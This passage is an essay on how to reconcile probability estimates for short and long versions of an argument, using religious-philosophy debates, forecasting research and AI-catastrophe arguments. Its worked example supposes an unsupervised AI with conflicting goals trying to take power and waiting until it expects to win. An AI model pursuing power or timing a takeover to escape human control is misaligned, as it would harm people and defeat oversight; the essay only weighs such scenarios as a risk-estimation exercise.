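Timothy McGrew criticised Plantinga for the same reason in *Has Plantinga refuted the historical argument?* (2004). According to Reasonable Faith's *#691 Problem of Dwindling Probabilities*, McGrew objected that Plantinga had kept the evidence fixed while adding more claims for it to support. According to the same article, Plantinga accepted McGrew's analysis but said he had been objecting to Swinburne's original way of putting the argument. Swinburne said he had always meant to add evidence as the argument went on. When the philosopher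 Thomas Crisp later revived something like Plantinga's argument, Lydia McGrew objected in *Of Generic Gods and Generic Men* (2018) that he was judging a particular historical argument without looking at its details.

Swinburne's own calculation starts with a 50% chance that God exists, based on evidence from nature. He then adds historical evidence about Jesus and concludes that God's existence, the Incarnation and the Resurrection together are more than 50% likely. The result depends on his claim that the historical evidence would be very improbable if there were no God, which a sceptic will dispute. Swinburne also accepts that, given all the same evidence, God's existence alone must be more probable than the three claims together.

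In 2021 Carlsmith gave a 65% chance to his first premise alone. Someone who has since seen strong evidence for the later premises could reasonably give more than 65% to all six together. But for a reader who has already considered all of today's evidence, adding a premise can't make the whole list more probable. Adding a step to an argument therefore helps the case only if the writer also gives evidence for that step that the reader hadn't considered.

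A cumulative argument also has to include the evidence against its conclusion. The pseudonymous blogger exapologist (2007) makes this objection to cumulative arguments for God. Suppose five observations together make God's existence 90% likely. The blogger adds five more, including pointless suffering, the diversity of religions and studies that found prayer ineffective, and suggests that the probability falls to about 50%. The odds would then fall from 9:1 to 1:1, so the five unfavourable observations together would have to be nine times as likely if God doesn't exist as if God does. Zoellner similarly worried that long lists of reasons to fear AI may mostly reflect what their compilers were looking for.

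For example, Soares and Carlsmith discussed whether a serious AI accident would make people more careful. Soares pointed to the coronavirus pandemic, which cost trillions of dollars, and predicted that governments still wouldn't ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this fairly compelling, but replied that the much smaller nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island were also instructive. Bentham's Bulldog used Chernobyl in the same way, and Harms answered that countries kept running nuclear plants and building new ones. Whether someone expects humanity to ignore an AI accident or respond with a ban will depend on whether they list only the pandemic or only the reaction to Chernobyl.

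## How much should a reader discount a short or a long version?

Two versions of the same argument should get the same probability, however many premises each has. If a reader gives catastrophe a 30% chance after reading two premises and a 9% chance after reading five, at least one figure is wrong, but the gap alone isn't enough to tell which. Support theory predicts that such gaps will be common, because people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves.

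The short and long versions can get different probabilities without anyone making a mistake. The superforecasters gave 1% for Carlsmith's argument and 6% for a direct question, but the two covered different dates and outcomes, so the numbers didn't have to match. A list of steps can also get a lower probability than the short version because it leaves out other routes to the conclusion, though it should never get a higher one if the steps entail the conclusion.

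### When one person's estimates disagree

Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, studied what to do about inconsistent probability estimates. In one example, one of the three estimated the chances that another would die of heart failure (33%), cancer (27%), any other disease (23%) or an unnatural cause (12%). These cover every possibility but add up to only 95%. The three compared this to the problem of a surveyor whose measured angles and distances are geometrically inconsistent. The surveyor knows that some measurements are off and adjusts them until they fit together.

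The difficulty is deciding which figure to adjust. The statistician Leonard Savage had complained that probability theory detects inconsistencies but gives no guidance on removing them. In practice, he wrote, "we sacrifice the unsure opinion to the sure ones". Lindley and colleagues turned this into a formula. Suppose somebody thinks they have a 35% chance of dying of cancer. They also put their chance of getting cancer at 40%, and their chance of dying of it if they get it at 70%, which multiply to 28%. If the three figures are equally reliable and their errors are unrelated, the best compromise is

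reconciled estimate = direct + (product − direct) / (1 + a² + b²)

where a and b are the two figures that make up the product. Here it gives 0.35 + (0.28 − 0.35) / (1 + 0.16 + 0.49), or about 31%. The result is closer to 28% than to 35% because multiplying shrinks errors. If the 40% is one point too high, the product is only 0.7 points too high, whereas a one-point error in the direct estimate counts in full.

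This formula is risky for arguments about AI. Suppose a reader gives a 35% chance that extremely powerful AI would lead to catastrophe, then gives 80%, 50%, 40% and 60% to four steps between the two, which multiply to 9.6%. Extended to four steps, the formula gives the product more than seven times the weight of the direct estimate, and a reconciled figure of about 13%. With middling figures, each extra step makes the product look more reliable. But Yudkowsky objects that readers of long lists put most of the steps too low. Adding steps doesn't reduce an error that runs in the same direction at every step, so the formula would reproduce the multiple-stage fallacy.

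Lindley and colleagues allow for correlated errors. In an example about an energy crisis, combining a direct estimate with a stepwise one tripled the precision of the result when the errors were unrelated, but raised it by only half when they were moderately correlated. The reconciled probability was 67% in both cases. Their method can therefore give a reader reason to trust the answer less, but it doesn't correct a bias that affects every step. They also considered asking people to resolve their own inconsistencies, which they thought would often work, though they preferred an explicit model.

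### Averaging

A simpler remedy is to take the average. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, asked 101 students to guess the dates of 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity, and then to guess again. Before the second guess, some students had to assume that their first was wrong and think of reasons why. Averaging the two guesses reduced the error by 4.1% for these students and by 0.3% for those who just guessed again. Averaging a student's guess with somebody else's reduced it by 7.1%.

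Averaging two estimates helps when one is too high and the other too low. If the true value is 100, guesses of 110 and 80 average to 95, which is closer than either. Guesses of 110 and 120 average to 115, which is no better than picking one of them at random. A reader's estimates from a short and a long version may well fall on opposite sides of the truth, if missing steps inflate the first and cautious figures lower the second. But a reader who is too gloomy about technology in general will probably overestimate the risk both times, and averaging won't help much.

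*Harnessing the wisdom of the inner crowd* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2014) reviews later studies and concludes that averaging one's own estimates usually helps, though less than asking another person. People who chose between their own estimates didn't beat a plain average. Most of these studies concerned quantities such as dates and proportions, and the only one on confidence found no benefit.

In *How the “Wisdom of the Inner Crowd” Can Boost Accuracy*, Litvinova, Herzog and colleagues studied confidence ratings, which are closer to probabilities. They analysed three datasets in which people answered questions twice and rated their confidence each time. Averaging the two ratings was more accurate than keeping the higher one. Confidence is a poor guide on questions that most people get wrong, such as whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney. This is a reason to be careful with Savage's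 practice of siding with the surer opinion, at least when confidence is all there is to go on.

How people arrive at the new estimate also matters. In *The Psychology of Second Guesses* (2021), Gaertig and Simmons report nine studies with 8,465 participants. They asked some people whether their first guess was too high or too low before they guessed again. The question made people more likely to move further in the direction they had already gone. This reduced the benefit of averaging the two guesses, and sometimes reversed it, except when the right answer was extreme. Herzog and Hertwig's successful instructions included a similar question, but only after people had listed reasons why they might be wrong. A reader who has just estimated a short version should therefore start on the missing steps without first deciding that the estimate was too high.

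### Looking for the mistake

Averaging is useful when nobody knows where the error is. With two versions of an argument, a reader can look for it:

1. Estimate the short version and write the figure down.
2. Write out the hidden premises, until the steps lead to the conclusion.
3. Estimate each step, supposing that all the earlier ones are true.
4. Add the chance of reaching the conclusion by routes outside the list.
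5. If a gap remains, work out which step would have to change to close it. Then change either that step or the short estimate.

The short estimate has to come first, so that the multiplied figure can't influence it.

Suppose Maya reads a short version that says people will build extremely powerful AI, and that if they do, it will cause an existential catastrophe. She gives these premises probabilities of 90% and 35%, which multiply to 31.5%. She then writes out the steps hidden in the "if" premise and gets 8.6%.

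| Step | Maya, at first | Maya, after rethinking | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| People build extremely powerful AI | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| They let it pursue long-term goals without close supervision | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Its goals conflict seriously with theirs | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| It tries to take power from them | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| It succeeds, and they never recover | 60% | 80% | 5% |
| Product of the steps | 8.6% | 17.3% | 1.1% |
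| Other routes | not counted | 4.5% | 0.9% |
| Total | 8.6% | 21.8% | 2.0% |

Maya checks her estimates for the last two steps and finds that she made them without supposing the earlier steps were true. She had given 40% to an attempt to take power while thinking of AI systems in general, most of which would have no reason to try. She thinks 60% is more reasonable for an AI that has long-term goals that conflict with people's and that nobody is watching closely. She had also imagined a clumsy attempt. An AI that could choose its moment would probably wait until it expected to win, so she raises the last step to 80%.

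She then considers catastrophes that skip a step, such as a government using an obedient AI to seize permanent control. She gives these a 5% chance if people build extremely powerful AI. Multiplying by 90% adds 4.5 percentage points, which brings her total to about 22%.

That still leaves a gap between 22% and 31.5%. Maya had put the chance that powerful AI would lead to catastrophe at 35%, but her steps and other routes now add up to only 24%. To get back to 35%, she would have to raise the chance of a serious conflict of goals from 50% to 78%, the chance of an attempt to take power from 60% to 94%, or the chance of other routes from 5% to 16%. Raising either of the remaining steps to 100% wouldn't be enough.

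She decides that the conflict of goals is the cause. When she read the short version, she pictured an AI that was already hostile and overlooked the 50% chance that it wouldn't be. She keeps the 50% and lowers the 35% to 24%. Her figure for the short version has fallen by about three-tenths, and her figure for the long one has risen to 2.5 times its earlier value.

Tom gives the short version the same 31.5% as Maya and later agrees with her on the first four steps, but he finds that he doesn't believe the last one. He thinks an AI would need years of physical experiments and the cooperation of a great many people to defeat humanity for good, so he gives that step 5%, even supposing the AI has chosen when to act. Most of the other routes also seem to him to need such a victory, so he cuts them to 1%. His total is 2%, and his estimate for the "if" premise falls from 35% to about 2%.

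Maya and Tom agreed completely about the short version and now differ by a factor of 11, almost entirely because of one step it left out. Tom can't defend his 31.5% by appealing to the multiple-stage fallacy, because his low total comes from strongly doubting one step, not from multiplying many middling probabilities. He could still be wrong about that step, and he and Maya should argue about it.

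Consistent figures can also be wrong, since somebody who gives every version of the argument 1% is as consistent as somebody who gives every version 99%. There is some evidence that consistency and accuracy go together. Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022), in *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, tested novices, occasional players and experts on poker probabilities and found that people with more consistent judgements were also more accurate. According to *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (2018), adjusting people's estimates to obey the laws of probability can make the estimates more accurate. But Collins, Mandel and Karvetski (2023) found that giving more weight to the most consistent judges sometimes makes a group's forecast worse. The link may also be weaker for arguments about superintelligence than for poker, where the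 odds are known.

### Flaws that nobody has noticed

Maya's 22% assumes that her list is complete and her reasoning sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to allow for the chance that it isn't. They were concerned with reports on whether particle colliders could destroy the Earth. If a report puts the risk at one in a billion, they argue, that is only the risk if the report's argument is sound. The full probability of a catastrophe X is

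P(X) = P(X given the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(X given it is not) × P(not sound)

They illustrate this with a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion.

One safety analysis for an American collider needed about 30 steps to conclude that the risk from one type of disaster was below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, there was about a 0.3% chance that the analysis contained a mistake, which is far larger than the risk it reported. The analysis did contain a mistake, because it relied on the survival of the Earth and the stars without allowing for the fact that nobody would be around to notice if the Earth hadn't survived.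 Two researchers pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years, and their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower than the original.

A failed argument doesn't make its conclusion false. If Maya found a fatal flaw in her reasoning, she should return not to zero but to the probability she would give catastrophe without it, based on things such as other arguments and expert opinion. If that probability is 10% and she thinks there is a 30% chance of a fatal flaw, her 22% estimate becomes 0.7 × 22% + 0.3 × 10%, or about 18%.

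The same allowance has a much larger effect on extreme estimates. Harms guesses that Yudkowsky is about 99% sure of catastrophe if people build a strong superintelligence without any breakthrough in alignment, though Yudkowsky opposes giving such figures. A reader who found an argument for 99% convincing, but made Maya's allowance for flaws, would end up at 72%. Very low estimates rise. Thorstad's figures for Carlsmith's six premises multiply to 0.00002%. If there is a 1% chance that his reasoning has a serious flaw, and only a 0.1% chance of catastrophe in that case, this adds 0.001 percentage points, fifty times his original figure.

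Nobody can measure the chance of a flaw in an argument about superintelligence. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal's papers got as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. They also cite hospital studies that found errors in about 1–2% of drug doses. Arguments about AI probably have a higher error rate than either, because they depend on untested ideas about machines that don't exist yet, and nobody can check their conclusions.

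The allowance shouldn't repeat doubts the reader has already counted. Maya's 50% for a conflict of goals already covers the chance that the goals won't conflict. The 30% is for problems she hasn't noticed in her list, such as a missing step or a figure she wrongly believes to be conditional. In 1954, the designers of an American nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Their theory was fine, but they had left one of the reactions out of their model.

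A long argument that critics have checked line by line may deserve a smaller allowance than a short one that hides the same steps.

Backup arguments, which matter only if earlier ones fail, also add length, but they reduce the discount. A 2008 study of the Large Hadron Collider argued that any tiny black holes it made would evaporate. In case that was wrong, the study argued that black holes that didn't evaporate would probably keep their electric charge, and that cosmic rays would then have produced dangerous ones long ago. In case that was wrong too, it argued that the black holes would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praise this structure, but they still wanted more work on the chance that all the arguments were mistaken.

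### Who chose the length, and why?

Whoever presents an argument chooses how many steps to show, and often wants a particular answer. Ord and colleagues warn that people who want a result are likely to reach it, whether they hope to show that something is safe or dangerous. A person arguing for catastrophe can leave out a doubtful step, perhaps without noticing, because it seems obvious to them. A sceptic can divide one obstacle into three and ask for a probability for each.

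Pessimists sometimes have reason to make long arguments, and optimists short ones. Pinker's suggestion that people simply not build a malevolent computer is a very short argument for safety, while Soares's argument for expecting catastrophe is a long list of things that have to go right to avoid it. Writers benefit from listing many requirements for the outcome they think unlikely, or few for the one they expect.

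An argument can also be short for innocent reasons. Harms describes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as an introductory book for the general public that its authors deliberately kept short. He is inclined to think that a non-expert who finishes it as pessimistic as its authors has made a mistake. He writes that after reading a single book on a wild, controversial topic, "you should not wind up extremely confident". In a footnote he limits this to disputed claims that the reader can't immediately check.

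Harms's reason is that Yudkowsky and Soares became pessimistic after spending years looking for ways to align a superintelligence and failing to find one, and a reader of a short introduction hasn't shared that experience. He adds that the book's title could be true even though the book doesn't give a newcomer enough evidence to be sure of it.

This is a sensible position, and simple arithmetic supports it. Skilled writers can make a good case for a false claim, especially when they decide what to include. Suppose, then, that a book this persuasive is only five times as likely if its thesis is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, a reader who starts at 10% should then move to about 36%. To reach 99%, the reader would need a book about 900 times as likely if its thesis is true. The years of failed research are evidence too, but the reader has to take them largely on trust, and other researchers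 who have worked on the same problem are more hopeful.

The same calculation applies to a sceptic's list of obstacles because, as Zoellner pointed out, anyone can collect considerations on one side of a question.

A writer's motive suggests where to look for weaknesses, though not how much to discount the argument. The reader can ask what else would have to be true in a short case for catastrophe, and whether each stage in a long case against it could really fail once the earlier ones had happened. Ord and colleagues recommend splitting the work between two teams, one trying to estimate the risk objectively and the other playing devil's advocate, who then criticise each other in turn. A single reader can do something similar by asking a friend who disagrees to write the version the reader would find least comfortable. In Herzog and Hertwig's experiment, another person's guess improved accuracy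 more than a student's own attempt to find fault with their first guess.

### Why not use a fixed penalty?

It would be less work to take, say, 10% off an argument's probability for each premise it states, or 20% for each one it leaves out. A fixed rule would also be harder to abuse, because someone who is free to rethink each step, as Maya did, can keep going until they like the answer.

If a reader discounts an argument for each premise it states, the size of the discount depends on how the writer divided up the argument. Carlsmith's six-premise version comes to 5.1% and his three-premise version to 4.6%. Taking off 10% for each premise lowers these to 2.7% and 3.4%, which reverses their order only because one is split into more premises. The discount also counts the same doubt twice, because each premise's probability already allows for the premise being false.

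The penalty gives impossible results when the reader applies it to both sides. Maya puts the chance of catastrophe at 22% and the chance of no catastrophe at 78%. If the case for each has five premises, the penalty cuts these to 13% and 46%, which leaves a 41% chance that neither happens.

Applying the same penalty to every missing premise has a different problem, because some premises are nearly certain and others are very doubtful. If an argument leaves out ten premises that are each 99.9% likely, a 20% penalty for each cuts its probability by 89%, when the right reduction is about 1%. The short version that Maya and Tom read hides four steps, so the penalty cuts 31.5% to 13% for both of them. That is too low for Maya, whose careful answer was 22%, and too high for Tom, whose careful answer was 2%.

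Even a tiny penalty for each item gives a misleading result if the list is long enough. In Harms's parody, taking off 1% for each year of a century makes doom look likely.

The worry about abuse is justified, though. Readers can partly guard against it by writing down a reason for each change before they recalculate, and by looking as hard for reasons to lower a step as to raise it. Maya raised two steps and lowered none, which ought to make her a little suspicious of her changes.

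A mechanical rule is most useful when a reader can't find out why two estimates differ. If Maya hadn't been able to explain why her steps gave 22% and her short estimate was 31.5%, she could have averaged them to get about 27%. The experiments on people's own estimates suggest that this would usually be better than choosing one of the two. Tom shouldn't average his 31.5% and 2%, because he has found out why the higher figure was wrong.
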